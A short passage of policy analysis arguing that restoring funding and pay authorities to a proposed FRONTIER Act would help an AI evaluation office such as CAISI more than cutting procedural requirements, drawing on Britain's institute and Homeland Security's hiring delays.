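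Britain's institute had no legal powers but built a strong technical team with a far larger budget than CAISI's, which suggests that pay matters more than procedure. But poor pay and heavy procedure make each other worse. An office with ten lawyers and no engineers can follow every required step and still approve a useless test, while good engineers who spend their days answering comments may leave. Homeland Security's seven-year wait for its own pay system shows that hiring can be delayed as well. If Congress could change only one thing in the FRONTIER Act before passing it, restoring the June draft's money and pay powers would probably help more in the Act's first year than removing any single procedure.
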